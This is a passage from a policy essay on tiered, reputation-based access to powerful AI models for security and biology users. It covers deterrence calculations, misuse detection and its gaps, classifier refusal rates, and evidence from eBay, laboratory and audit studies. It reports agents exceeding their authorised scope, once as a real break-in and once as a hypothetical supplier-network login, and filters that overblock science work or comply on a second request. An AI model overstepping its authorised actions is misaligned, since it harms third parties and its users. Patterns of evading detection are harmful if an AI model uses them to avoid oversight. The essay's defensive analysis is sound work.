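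A $100,000 deposit would raise the largest gain the threat deters from $29,400 to $59,400. It would work even in a user's last month if the provider held it for some time after she left. But it would raise the expected loss on the hospital job from $9,800 to $19,800, and many independent researchers could not afford it. Friedman and Resnick point out that a deposit, unlike an entry fee, needs a trusted authority to decide who has broken the rules. If the provider is that authority, the forfeited money should go to someone else.

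The provider could audit randomly chosen sessions by asking the owners of the systems involved whether they had authorised the tests. If this raised the detection probability from 30% to 50%, the threat would deter misuse worth up to $49,000. Random selection does not single out people who do sensitive work, but the audits expose clients' confidential information to the auditor, and some clients will refuse.

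Caps matter because a good score does not limit how much damage its holder can do. *AgentValve* (2026), a paper on payments between AI agents, discusses public registries where agents post feedback about one another. It cites a measurement in which a single top rating lifted the median rated agent above a typical trust threshold, at a median cost of under six cents on the Ethereum blockchain. An agent that uses such a score to decide whether to pay could lose any amount, because the score does not limit the size of the payment.

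An access tier could have the same weakness. If exploits sell for $5,000 each, a lifetime cap of five exploits per account limits the gain from misuse to $25,000, which is below the $29,400 at which the threat stops deterring misuse. But someone with ten accounts could make $250,000, so the cap has to apply to each verified person or organisation. A busy tester might also reach the cap through legitimate work and would need a way to have it raised.

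If records expired after a year, the researcher's expected loss on the hospital job would fall to about $2,100, which is still more than the $1,000 fee. The threat would deter only misuse worth up to $6,300. Expiry reduces caution and deterrence by the same proportion because it doesn't improve accuracy. Theory also doesn't identify one ideal record length. Kaya and Roy (2020) modeled repeated sales in which buyers see a limited part of the seller's history, and found that the overall gains from trade don't consistently rise or fall as records get longer.

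Appeals do more to improve the ratio. Suppose they clear 90% of wrongly flagged users, but also 20% of the guilty. The threat then deters misuse worth up to $23,500, and the researcher's expected loss drops to $980, so she takes the hospital job. If the provider suspended her for a month while it heard the appeal, her expected loss would rise to about $1,160 and she would turn the job down again. Reviewers therefore need to be quick as well as accurate, or let users keep their access during the appeal if the evidence against them is weak.

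## What a clean record can and cannot show

A user may go a year without a recorded violation because she resisted temptation, because she never felt any, or because the provider missed what she did. How much that year proves depends on how many chances she had to misuse the model and how likely the provider was to notice if she took one.

### How many clean chances are enough

Surgeons face a similar problem when a new operation has not yet harmed anyone. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, reminded colleagues who claimed zero deaths or complications that the true risk could still be substantial. If an event has not happened in $n$ cases, and $n$ is above 30, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about

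$$\frac{3}{n}$$

The rule of three gives a 95% upper confidence limit of about $3/n$ on a user's misuse rate after $n$ chances without misuse. If a user misuses a fraction $p$ of her chances, the probability that she misuses none of $n$ chances is $(1-p)^n$, which falls to 5% when $p$ is about $3/n$. After 300 clean chances, the upper limit is therefore about 1%. Even at that rate, she would probably misuse at least one of her next 300 chances.

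The rule assumes that the provider detects every misuse. If the provider detects only 30%, as in the deterrence example, 300 chances with no detected misuse are still consistent with a misuse rate of up to 3.3%.

A clean record is also evidence only about queries that gave the user a real chance to do harm. Even if each of the eight or nine pathogen queries in Wybitul's average thousand was such a chance, and the provider saw them all, a user with a clean record over a thousand queries could still be misusing up to about 30% of her chances. She would need about 35,000 clean queries to lower that limit to 1%.

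Finally, the chances have to be independent. A patient misuser decides once to behave until promotion, so her 300 clean requests reflect a single decision, and the rule is almost useless for assessing her.

A provider can count relevant requests in its logs, but it has to estimate its detection rate some other way. It could have staff imitate misuse on test accounts and count how many of their attempts are detected. The estimate would probably be too high, since staff can imitate only the kinds of misuse they know about.

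### Most flagged users are honest

The rule of three uses only the user's own record. A provider also has some idea of how common misusers are. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback consider how to use such knowledge when nothing has yet gone wrong.

Suppose 100,000 people apply for a trusted tier and one in 1,000 is malicious. Probation in a lower tier catches 80% of impatient misusers, who misuse the model straight away, and wrongly flags 2% of honest users. Patient misusers avoid anything that could get them flagged.

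| | All misusers impatient | Half patient | All patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misusers with clean records | 20 | 60 | 100 |
| Honest users with clean records | 97,902 | 97,902 | 97,902 |
| Malicious share of clean records | 1 in 4,900 | 1 in 1,630 | 1 in 980 |
| Misusers flagged | 80 | 40 | 0 |
| Honest users flagged | 1,998 | 1,998 | 1,998 |
| Honest share of flagged users | 96% | 98% | 100% |

If every misuser is impatient, probation cuts the malicious share about fivefold. If they are all patient, the share rises slightly above the original 1 in 1,000, because probation removes only honest people.

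In the impatient case, a flag raises the chance that a user is malicious from 0.1% to almost 4%. But because honest applicants far outnumber misusers, a provider that demoted every flagged user would punish 25 honest users for each misuser it caught.

Human review helps, but less than one might expect. If reviewers clear 90% of the honest users and mistakenly clear 20% of the misusers, 64 misusers and about 200 honest users remain under suspicion, so about three-quarters of those still suspected are honest.

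These results depend heavily on the share of malicious applicants, which is unknown and may be higher in a tier that unlocks attack code. If one applicant in 100 were malicious, 71% of the users flagged before any review would be honest.

### From flagged requests to flagged users

The example assumes that probation flags 2% of honest *users*. Published figures for AI filters usually count requests or conversations, and even a low rate per request becomes a higher rate per user over a year.

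*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) tested filters that raised Claude's refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 real conversations. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) tested a newer system on a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The system's quick first check sent about 5.5% of traffic to a more careful second check, and the whole system refused 0.05% of traffic.

At a refusal rate of 0.05%, a user who sends 1,000 ordinary requests has about a 39% chance of being refused at least once, assuming that refusals are independent and equally likely for everyone. About 55 of her requests would go to the second check. To flag only 2% of honest users who each send 1,000 requests, the system could wrongly refuse only about one request in 50,000. Some refusals in the 0.05% may be deserved, but a provider can't treat each refusal as a violation.

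The average also hides large differences between users. Anthropic gave Claude Fable 5 a wider "safety margin" than earlier models, meaning its filters deliberately block more harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* cites Anthropic's figure that the filters send users to an older model in under 5% of sessions.

For scientists, the rate could be far higher. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports a test by Vals AI on graduate-level science questions. Fable 5 scored 93.18% when the older model could answer the questions Fable 5 refused, and 55.56% when refusals counted as failures, so the filters must have blocked more than a third of the questions on a standard exam. Anthropic explains in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* that it accepted many mistaken blocks because misuse in biology could be catastrophic.

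The filters also change. According to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, by September 2026 its biology filters were among those with the lowest false-positive rates. A biology flag from that month is probably better evidence than one from Fable 5's launch. A conduct record should therefore note which filter version raised each flag, or a researcher could lose a promotion because of a fault the provider has already fixed.

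### How misuse comes to light

The companies' threat reports cover only misuse that somebody found, so they cannot show how much goes undetected. They are more useful for showing what led investigators to the misuse they did find.

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page lists automated tools, its enforcement team, outside partners and public sources as ways it detects misuse. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gives examples from December 2025 to August 2026. In one, a filter blocked a grant application for research that could make a virus more dangerous. Investigators followed up and found a service supplying Claude to dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not operate. In another, outside researchers tipped the company off about a Russian-run propaganda operation at a radio station in the Central African Republic. Most of what the operation's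 account produced looked like the work of an ordinary local journalist.

Carelessness makes detection easier. KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) describes Russian operators who used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to their superiors about their own deceptions. Darren Linvill, who studies online influence operations at Clemson University, said this shortcut helped get them caught. More disciplined operators would have left much less evidence, so threat reports probably overrepresent careless ones.

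Some misuse cannot be seen in any single request. Anthropic found a network of dating apps on which Claude played more than 4,700 invented people. Over two weeks, Claude sent about 2.36 million messages and talked to at least 25,000 real people, and no single exchange revealed the fraud. Another user was buying goods for Russian customers, including defence firms, and each price enquiry looked ordinary. Hu and colleagues' trust score would probably have rated both accounts highly.

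Filters also miss things they might have caught. Anthropic admits that its safeguards "did not perform uniformly" against Chinese security agencies monitoring dissidents. In one case Claude refused at first but complied when the user asked again. In another it complied over many sessions.

Detection can take longer than a probation period. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* reports that an Iranian operation placed nearly 100 articles under invented names between July 2025 and October 2026, when OpenAI announced the account bans. That is long enough to complete a twelve-month probation, but OpenAI did not disclose how many accounts the operation used, so it is unclear whether any single account lasted that long.

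Investigators can also misjudge which users are most dangerous. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity. They scored each from 0 to 100 on how much risk the model's help created. Technical skill and the number of attack techniques only weakly predicted the score, with correlations of 0.28 and 0.27, each accounting for less than a tenth of the variation. The actor with the maximum score used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk actors did.

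The best single marker was lateral movement, or moving from one compromised machine to others on the same network. The 54 actors who used Claude for it averaged 56.4, against 46.8 for the whole group. Penetration testers also do this in their work. All 832 accounts belonged to people Anthropic had already judged malicious, so the study doesn't show whether lateral movement would distinguish an attacker from an authorized tester.

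None of the cyber cases in Anthropic's September report involved Fable or Mythos. Anthropic credits the safeguards on those models, though tight limits on who can use Mythos may also have helped. But nobody can put a useful upper limit on the rate of misuse without knowing how many chances users had to misuse the models and how much misuse Anthropic would have caught.

### Choosing what to record

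Filter flags work best as a reason to look more closely. A violation confirmed by a person who has read the conversation deserves much more weight, though even that reviewer may be unable to tell what the user intended. Anthropic describes two researchers who used Claude to design or redesign toxins, apparently for medical purposes. Its filters let most of the work through by design, and the company says it cannot reliably judge intent in such technical fields. It banned both researchers for using Claude from unsupported regions.

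A ban is ambiguous too. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* lists repeated policy violations, an unsupported location and breaches of the terms of service as possible reasons for one. Someone who knows only that Anthropic banned an account cannot tell whether its user was planning to poison someone or was a student who signed up in an unsupported country.

Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 11.4 million bans in the first half of 2026, up from 1.45 million in the previous six months. One operation can run thousands of accounts, so this increase doesn't mean that the number of dangerous people rose eightfold. For example, Anthropic traced 5,380 fraudulent accounts to a network used by the Chinese developer Moonshot AI.

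Users appealed 398,000 times in the same half-year, and Anthropic overturned 42,000 bans, or about 11% of the number of appeals. The figure for the second half of 2024 was about 4%, according to Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025). Neither percentage measures how many bans were wrong, because someone running thousands of fake accounts may not bother to appeal and an honest user may not know how. The overturned bans show that a conduct record must allow corrections, and that anyone who copied the original entry needs to receive them.

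Providers should record security lapses separately from misconduct. In several of Anthropic's cases, attackers stole customers' API keys and ran their operations through them. One person attacked European political parties and media this way for a month, and the activity blended in with the owners' own. It would be unfair to treat such attacks as the owners' misconduct. But someone who leaves a key exposed in public code may do the same with a key to a more dangerous model, so a provider can reasonably delay her promotion until she fixes the problem.

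Trusted users are also attractive targets. One Russian-speaking criminal group attacked about thirty AI companies in four days while trying to get into an unreleased Claude model. It failed, but one careless company might have given it access.

Responsible disclosures, in which a researcher reports a flaw to the software's owner, can count in a user's favour, but they are open to abuse. One extortionist in Anthropic's report claimed to have collected bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that he had also broken into and blackmailed. If that is true, he could have presented both payments as proof of good conduct. A provider should therefore ask whether the owner had authorised the research and whether the researcher accessed more than necessary. It can also give more weight to a long series of disclosures to different owners than to one impressive disclosure.

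All of this requires evidence that reviewers can revisit. Forrester reports that Anthropic requires 30-day retention of all traffic to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. If a provider then deleted the conversations, a reviewer deciding on promotion after a year could read only the last month and would have to trust the flags and notes for the other eleven. Zero data retention leaves even less to review, and scientists using the service that Anthropic uncovered reached Claude through a zero-retention arrangement, which hid their conversations.

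### Conduct that a low-tier record omits

A provider learns little about how someone will use a strong model from watching them use a weak one for a year. A model that only explains known flaws gives the penetration tester nothing she could sell for $5,000, so she has not yet had to resist that temptation. A clean record in the middle tier of the earlier example is better evidence, because a user there could misuse the model's help in confirming a flaw. But someone who needs complete attack code to do harm still has a good reason to wait for a higher tier.

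The record also covers only activity on the provider's own systems. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) warns that operators may use different models at different stages of an operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a likely Russian operation that returned after an earlier disruption and used ChatGPT to write prompts for other companies' video models. The dating apps likewise used models from several developers for separate tasks.

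Splitting work between providers can make a customer's record with a strict provider look better than it should. One service for life scientists used a competitor's more permissive model for requests that Claude would refuse. Claude's logs would then contain mostly the harmless part of the work, while the competitor received the rest. Sharing records would help if both companies kept them, but it could not cover models that people run on their own machines.

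Staff turnover also weakens an organisation's record as evidence. If a quarter of a testing team leaves each year, only about 56% of its original members remain after two years. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) describes a North Korean scheme to get jobs by fraud. Someone hired that way could gain trusted access through the firm's record without going through probation.

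Honest staff can also provide cover for a dishonest employer. The Russian operation that OpenAI uncovered in October 2026 ran a fake think-tank in Latin America whose local employees apparently did not know who they were working for. They interviewed experts and wrote reports. If they had used ChatGPT under the think-tank's name, their harmless work would have counted in its favour. A provider therefore needs to know who controls an organisation as well as how its staff behave.

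### When an agent exceeds its instructions

A conduct record normally attributes everything done through an account to its holder. This attribution becomes unreliable when the user hands a task to an AI agent, which may take steps she never asked for. OpenAI warns that models with reduced safeguards carry risks from both misuse and misalignment, where the model itself acts against its user's or developer's intentions. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6-Cyber, which it released to Red users the following month, was not involved.

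Suppose a hospital gives the tester permission to attack one of its servers, and she asks an agent to find out how far an intruder could get. The agent discovers a password for a supplier's network, logs in and copies some files as proof. Her record now includes an unauthorised break-in. If the provider treats the break-in as misuse, it demotes someone who meant no harm. If it excuses her because her instructions were lawful, real misusers will learn to give vague instructions and blame the agent.

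The provider can judge such cases better if it keeps separate records of the user's instructions, the permissions she gave the agent and the agent's actions. OpenAI advises security teams to run agents in isolated environments and specify which systems and actions they have authorised. It also recommends an automatic review mode in Codex, its coding agent, which checks actions that need elevated permissions before the agent takes them. A tester who skipped all of this was careless, and the provider could treat her carelessness like an exposed key. If she set clear limits and the agent got around them, the provider should record the failure against the model instead of her.

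Promotion makes the problem harder because it may give the user a different model. Her careful year with the old model is evidence about her, but it cannot show whether the new one will stay within its instructions. The provider can learn more about that by pooling results from everyone who uses the new model. If she runs 300 agent tasks without an unauthorised step, the rule of three gives a 95% upper limit of 1% on the failure rate, and 30,000 such tasks across all users would lower that limit to 0.01%. Both figures assume that the tasks are independent and that the provider sees every failure. The provider would have to start counting again with each new model.

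## Experiments and marketplace data on reputation

Economists have tested several of these ideas on students, eBay sellers and Indian factories. The stakes were usually small, but the studies show how people behave when someone keeps a record of their conduct.

### What a good record earns on eBay

An eBay buyer usually pays before the seller ships, so she has to trust a stranger. In the early 2000s, each side could rate the other positive, neutral or negative after a sale, and every listing showed the seller's score, which was positive ratings minus negative ones. Experienced sellers tend to have higher scores, but they also write better descriptions and answer questions faster, so comparing sellers' prices doesn't isolate what a rating is worth. Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues solved this problem in *The value of reputation on eBay* (2006) by having one seller trade under several names.

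The seller was John Swanson, a postcard dealer and co-author, whose score was above 2,000 with a single negative rating. He opened seven new accounts and put together 200 pairs of similar lots of old postcards. He listed one lot from each pair, chosen at random, under his established name and the other under a new one. The two listings were two weeks apart and had the same starting price, and he gave the same service under every name.

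After dropping two pairs with mismatched starting prices, Resnick and colleagues found that the established account sold 63% of its lots and the new accounts 56%. They estimated that buyers would pay 8.1% more for the established name, or $1.23 on a lot at the median price of $14.99. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% less to 19% more, so the size of the premium is very uncertain. Some of the premium may come from buyers who already knew the dealer. People who had rated him before the experiment made up 24% of the bidders on the established account's lots and 11% on the new accounts' lots, counting each person once per lot.

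In a second experiment, the researchers bought lots from three of the new accounts and left each account one or two complaints that the goods were worse than described. Swanson then sold 35 more pairs. The accounts with complaints sold 40% of their lots and those without sold 46%, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and prices did not clearly differ.

The researchers suspect that buyers looked only at the net score on the listing, which one complaint barely changed, and never opened the comments. The fake complaints may also have looked suspicious, because they came from accounts with no history and one seller received two within a minute.

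Buyers who ignored real complaints were missing useful information. In earlier eBay data on sellers with 5 to 20 positive ratings, 0.71% of sales ended in a neutral or negative rating when the seller had a spotless record, compared with 2.5% when the seller had exactly one earlier blemish. The 2.5% figure rests on only seven bad sales out of 280, but it suggests that one violation in a short record is a useful warning. Among sellers with at least 500 positive ratings, one earlier blemish made no visible difference.

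An AI provider that subtracted violations from a total of clean queries would hide them in the same way. A reviewer should see each confirmed violation separately, alongside the number of relevant requests. eBay's experience supports this. In 2003 it began showing the percentage of positive ratings next to the net score, and Resnick and colleagues cite evidence that negative ratings affected prices only after that change.

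### After the first complaint

Cabral and Hortacsu (2010), in *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation*, followed individual eBay sellers over time. A seller's weekly sales grew by 5% a week before the first negative rating and shrank by 8% a week afterwards. If each rate lasted for four weeks, a seller with a negative rating would end up with weekly sales about 41% lower than a seller without one.

Further complaints arrived 25% faster than the first and did much less damage. One possible reason is that a seller with a spoiled record has less to protect and so takes less care. If AI users react the same way, that is another reason to let a demoted user earn back her tier.

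The data cannot prove that the rating caused the fall in sales. A seller who takes on too many orders may ship late, receive a complaint and then cut back, and his sales would have fallen even without the complaint.

Cabral and Hortacsu also found that sellers with worse reputations were more likely to leave eBay, and that sellers received complaints more often just before leaving than over their whole career. Some may have decided to leave and then cheated their last customers, while others may have left because the complaints had already ruined their business. A provider would want to distinguish the two groups, since only the first resembles a user who misuses a tier because she is about to lose it anyway.

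*The Dynamics of Seller Reputation* (Cabral and Hortacsu, 2004), an earlier version of the study, describes how someone could build a record by buying inexpensive items and paying promptly before selling anything. This worked because ratings earned as a buyer counted towards the same score as ratings earned as a seller. But paying promptly for a postcard is weak evidence that a person will ship a laptop. A trust score for AI access would have the same weakness if users could raise it by asking harmless questions about cooking.

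### Strangers, records and regular partners

Laboratory experiments can remove the differences between sellers that complicate market data. In *How Effective Are Electronic Reputation Mechanisms?* (2004), Bolton, Katok and Ockenfels had 144 students trade over 30 rounds. In each round, a buyer could keep 35 cents or pay it to a seller for an item worth 50 cents to the buyer. If the seller shipped the item, both ended the round with 50 cents. If the seller kept the money and the item, the seller ended with 70 cents and the buyer with nothing.

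The researchers ran three markets, with 48 students in each. In the first, buyers met a new seller every round and knew nothing about her. In the second, they also met new sellers but could see every earlier shipping decision. In the third, the same two students traded throughout, taking turns to buy and sell.

| Market | How often buyers bought | How often they bought from a seller with no history |
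|---|---|---|
| Strangers without records | 37% | 65% |
| Strangers with records | 56% | 77% |
| Regular partners | 83% | 93% |

Strangers with records completed 2.8 times as many trades as strangers without them, and regular partners completed 1.8 times as many as strangers with records. The evidence that records made buyers more willing to buy is weaker than these figures suggest. Each market ran in only three sessions, and when whole sessions were compared, the difference in buying between the two strangers' markets narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

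Sellers' records predicted their behaviour. Buying from a seller who had shipped her last order brought the buyer an average of 40 cents, which means about 80% of these sellers shipped again. If the seller had kept the money last time, the average was 17 cents, so only about 34% shipped. Buyers noticed this and bought about twice as often from sellers who had shipped their last order.

In the market with records, buying from a newcomer brought 31 cents on average, less than the 35 cents a buyer had by not buying. The buyer learned whether the newcomer was honest, but the two would never meet again, so only later buyers could use that information. Between regular partners, the buyer used it himself, and buying from a newcomer brought 40 cents.

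An AI provider that keeps its own logs is in a similar position to the regular partner. If it admits an unknown researcher and she behaves well, it gains a customer it knows it can trust. If it had to share her record, its competitors would benefit from a risk it alone had taken. Bolton and colleagues' results suggest that a shared record gives weaker incentives than a lasting relationship, even when the record is accurate. But a private log doesn't stop a banned user from going to a competitor.

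Both in the markets with records and in those with regular partners, trade held up until the last two rounds and then collapsed. The students knew when the experiment would end, after which a good reputation would be worthless. This is close to what Kreps and Wilson's theory predicts. A few sellers still shipped in the final rounds, when they had nothing to gain, so some people are honest without an incentive.

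The laboratory records were also more complete and accurate than those in real marketplaces, because the computer reported every sale truthfully. On eBay, only about half of buyers left any feedback.

### Moving people between strict and lenient groups

Two experiments tested how strongly people respond to Harrington's scheme, which moves violators into a strictly inspected group until they pass an inspection.

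Cason and Gangadharan had 114 students repeatedly choose whether to comply with a rule, at a cost, or violate it. The lenient group faced a 20% chance of inspection and a fine of 50 experimental dollars. The strict group faced a 50% chance and a fine of 300. In the most informative setting, compliance cost 200, more than the strict group's expected fine of 150. Students in the strict group therefore gained from complying only if it gave them a good chance of returning to the lenient group.

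The researchers varied the chance that a passed inspection led to release. The theory predicted that nobody in the strict group would violate when that chance was 90%, and that everybody would when it was 10%. The students violated in 37% of choices when the chance was 90% and in 49% when it was 10%. With practice the gap grew, to 29% against 47%. The prospect of release changed their behaviour in the expected direction, but by much less than the theory predicts.

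Cason and Gangadharan explain this with a model in which people make mistakes, but fewer when mistakes cost them more. Risk aversion did not help explain the results. The model suggests that deterrence weakens gradually as the gain from misuse rises, rather than ending at a sharp limit. In the earlier calculation, the threat of losing her tier deters the penetration tester from misuse worth up to $29,400. If users behave like these students, some will misuse the tier for $20,000 and some will refuse $40,000. An AI provider therefore needs to threaten a loss well above the gain it wants to deter.

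When students had a 90% chance of release from the strict group, those in the lenient group broke the rules 89% of the time, as often as the theory predicts. Across both groups, students broke the rules in about 70% of their choices. These results are a strong reason not to relax the monitoring of trusted users.

*The Good, the Bad, and the Regulator* (Clark, Friesen and Muller, 2004) compared Harrington's scheme with ordinary random inspection and with Friesen's version, which moves people into the strict group at random. Friesen's scheme needed slightly fewer inspections, but Harrington's did well on compliance per inspection. Under Harrington's scheme, participants complied 12% of the time in the lenient group and 75% in the strict one. The results were similar to Cason and Gangadharan's, even though Clark and colleagues labelled the choices "Option A" and "Option B" while Cason and Gangadharan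 used words like "violate". The students were apparently responding more to the payoffs than to the disapproval in the wording.

An older experiment on tax reporting, which Cason and Gangadharan describe, is directly useful to AI providers. Alm and colleagues compared two rules for what happened after someone was caught cheating. Under the first, the auditor checked the person's future returns, and people cheated until they were caught, then reported honestly until the checks stopped. Under the second, the auditor went back through past returns, so a single discovery could expose all of the person's earlier cheating. People complied more under the second rule.

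An AI provider with stored logs can reread last year's conversations, whereas a pollution inspector usually can't go back and measure last year's smoke. The provider could promise to review a user's whole history after any confirmed violation. This would be a risk for someone who probes the safeguards now and then, but not for a patient misuser. The rule would work only for customers whose conversations the provider keeps for long enough.

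### Who writes the record

The laboratory studies assumed that inspections were accurate. In the Indian state of Gujarat, each factory chose and paid the private auditor who measured its pollution, so an auditor who reported bad results risked losing the customer. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a different arrangement in a two-year field experiment, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. The sample was 473 industrial plants, according to J-PAL's *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India*.

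Some of the plants had auditors assigned to them at random and paid from a common pool, while the others continued to hire their own. Independent teams then measured the pollution again so the researchers could check the auditors' reports.

Auditors hired by the plants tended to report emissions just below the legal limit, although the true figures were typically higher. Under the new arrangement, auditors reported more truthfully, and far fewer plants received a false report of compliance. Changing the auditors' incentives, while leaving the legal limits the same, was enough to make the plants cut their pollution.

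3ie (2019), a body that funds and reviews evaluations of development programmes, points out that the false readings clustered just under the limit, a pattern that anyone checking records can look for. If a trusted tier required twelve months with no more than two flags, and an unusual number of applicants had exactly two, the provider would have reason to recheck how the flags were counted.

The result also qualifies the case for the third-party certificates that Wybitul prefers and Anthropic accepts. A certifier whom the applicant chooses and pays has the same motive as the auditors in Gujarat. A provider could instead assign certifiers and pay them from a fund to which all applicants contribute.

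The experiment changed how auditors were chosen, where their pay came from and how their work was checked all at once, so it can't show which change mattered most. Pollution is also much easier to check than intent, because a second team can put a probe in the same chimney.

Customer ratings have other biases. In the eBay data that Resnick and colleagues cite, sellers received a negative rating only 1% of the time. Good service may be part of the reason, but buyers may also fear retaliation, since a buyer who complains can expect a complaint in return when both sides rate each other. In *Engineering Trust*, Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels (2012) ran laboratory experiments based on patterns from eBay and other sites. They found that this reciprocity distorts the record and reduces trade, and that changing how feedback flows through the system can make ratings more accurate.

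Ratings can also rise over time until they no longer distinguish between the people being rated. Filippas, Horton and Golden (2022) documented this in *Reputation Inflation*, a study of an online labour market where employers increasingly gave freelancers top marks. They compared the scores with the wording of the written reviews and concluded that better work explained only part of the rise. Employers did not want to harm a freelancer's prospects, and a middling score did more harm as high scores became normal. Employers were more candid in private ratings, but these also began to rise once the site published them in aggregate.

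Anthropic accepts a client reference as part of the evidence from small testing firms, and references have the same problem. A hospital that hired a careless tester has little to gain by telling an AI company, and it may need her again. The hospital would probably be more honest if the company asked a specific question, such as whether she had gone outside the agreed systems, and kept the answer from her.

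One response to high scores is to set a stricter standard, as eBay did in 2009 when it replaced its badge for established sellers with one that was harder to get. *Raising the Bar* (Hui, Saeedi, Spagnolo and Tadelis, 2023) compared hundreds of product categories, which differed widely in how many sellers lost their badge. More new sellers entered the categories where badges had become scarcer, and they included more very good and more very bad sellers. A newcomer without a badge looks less suspicious when few established sellers have one. Similarly, if an AI provider promoted nearly every verified user, the rest would face more suspicion than they deserved, so a demanding top tier could help honest newcomers in the tiers below.

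Sellers can also buy good reviews. *The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2022) tracked about 1,500 Amazon products whose sellers used private Facebook groups to recruit people to write five-star reviews in return for a refund. Ratings and sales rose while the sellers were buying reviews and fell after they stopped. The share of one-star reviews then went up, which suggests that many of the products were poor. Amazon deleted many of the fake reviews, but often only after they had raised ratings and sales. Individual entries in a conduct record are harder to buy if the record is made from a provider's own logs, though someone could still buy the whole account.

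### Bug bounty scores

Bug bounty platforms are the closest thing in security to a reputation tier. On HackerOne, one of the largest, some companies' programmes are open to everyone. Others are private, and the platform invites researchers based partly on their scores. An invitation is worth having because a private programme may offer less competition and systems that few people have tested.

HackerOne's basic score rises by 7 points when a company resolves the flaw that a researcher reported. It stays the same if the report was merely informative, falls by 5 if the report did not apply, and falls by 10 if it was spam. Reports that earn large bounties bring extra points. Because a researcher could collect a high total by sending in many reports, the platform also calculates averages. The one it calls Signal is roughly the average number of points per report, leaving out the extra points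 for bounties. Nine resolved reports and one piece of spam give

$$\frac{9 \times 7 - 10}{10} = 5.3$$

out of a possible 7. Ten trivial but valid reports give a perfect 7, which is why a separate average, Impact, reflects the bounties.

These scores mostly measure skill and judgement. An honest beginner who misunderstands a programme's scope loses points, and the scores, like vulnerability credits, leave out any flaw that a researcher sells instead of reporting. HackerOne handles misconduct, such as threatening a company or disclosing a flaw without permission, separately through warnings and bans. An AI provider could reasonably use a high score as evidence that an applicant does real security work, but it would need to ask about warnings for evidence of restraint.

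In 2022 HackerOne announced that one of its employees had read researchers' confidential reports and sent the same flaws to the affected companies under another name, to collect bounties for work he had not done. Anyone who can read the evidence behind a reputation can misuse it, including an AI provider's reviewers, who would be reading unpublished attack code.

AI has since weakened the link between a good score and a skilled person. In June 2025, an automated penetration tester built by the company XBOW reached the top of HackerOne's American leaderboard. Its reports described real flaws, so the score accurately reflected its results. But those results came from a system that its owner could change or sell, and the score was little evidence of how any particular person behaves with a powerful tool.

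Daniel Stenberg, who leads the curl project, wrote in July 2025 that about a fifth of that year's submissions to its bug bounty programme looked like AI-generated junk, and that only about 5% of all submissions had turned out to be real vulnerabilities. Volunteers had to spend time reading each one. He considered charging a fee to submit a report or dropping the payments, and curl ended its bounty at the end of January 2026.

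A 10-point penalty does little to deter someone who can open another account, as the theory of cheap pseudonyms predicts. Before language models, writing a convincing false bug report took effort, which discouraged many people. Programmes that want to avoid a flood of these reports have good reason to rely more on invitations. This protects their staff, but it also makes old scores more valuable and gives newcomers fewer places to earn a score. An AI provider that gave credit for bug reports would add to the problem, because people would then send them for access as well as money.

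### Why misuse is harder to deter than a bad sale

The laboratory and market studies agree most closely that behavior worsens as a relationship nears its end. Students stopped shipping in the last two rounds, and eBay sellers received more complaints shortly before they left. The eBay pattern could have other explanations, but the laboratory results show that a known ending is enough to produce such a decline. Both kinds of study also suggest that people respond to records when they can see them and expect to need them again.

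The temptation to cheat is much larger for an AI provider's users than for sellers in a postcard marketplace. Suppose a postcard dealer sells 100 lots a month at the median price. By Resnick and colleagues' estimate, he earns an extra $123 a month because of his reputation. At the monthly discount factor of 0.98 used for the penetration tester, that income is worth about $6,000 today if he keeps it permanently. He could gain about $15 by cheating one buyer. Even if a complaint destroyed only 1% of his reputation's value, and only half of cheated buyers complained, his expected loss would be $30, more than he gained by cheating. The penetration tester's tier is worth $98,000 to her, but a single theft might bring her $1 million.

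Victims also provide most of the evidence on eBay. A buyer whose parcel never arrives knows about the problem and who is responsible. A hospital whose records are stolen may not notice for months, and may never learn that the thief used an AI model, let alone which account. Without that information, the hospital cannot add the harm to the right record, even though it knows the most about the harm.

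Marketplaces identify dishonest sellers from cheating that has already happened. The finding that one early blemish predicts more trouble came from 28 bad sales among 3,228, and each usually did no more harm than disappointing a customer. An AI provider could not wait for 28 serious attacks to learn which warning signs matter. It could collect a similar number of cases of lesser misconduct, such as account sharing, testing systems outside the agreed scope, or leaving keys exposed. These happen more often, do less damage and are easier to confirm, so the marketplace evidence is a better guide to them than to serious attacks. Nobody has shown whether a user who avoids lesser misconduct is also less likely to commit a rare and serious attack.

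## Programmes that reward a good record with lighter control

Governments have rewarded good records in fields where failures can kill people, and independent evaluators have studied four such schemes closely. One lets teenagers earn a full driving licence in stages. The other three, all American, offer lighter control to factories, workplaces and trading companies.

| Scheme | Entry rule | Reward | Check |
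|---|---|---|---|
| Graduated driver licensing | Some months on a learner's permit and a road test; in many places, no recent traffic convictions | Driving alone, then at night and with young passengers | Police stops, court records and crash reports |
| Performance Track, run by the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) | No criminal environmental conviction in five years and no significant civil violation in three; an environmental management system, improvement goals and community outreach | Low priority for routine inspections, less paperwork, public recognition | Annual self-reports and visits to a minority of members |
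| Voluntary Protection Programs, run by the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) | Injury rates below the industry average and a safety system that passes an on-site review | No routine inspections | Annual self-reports and a new review every few years |
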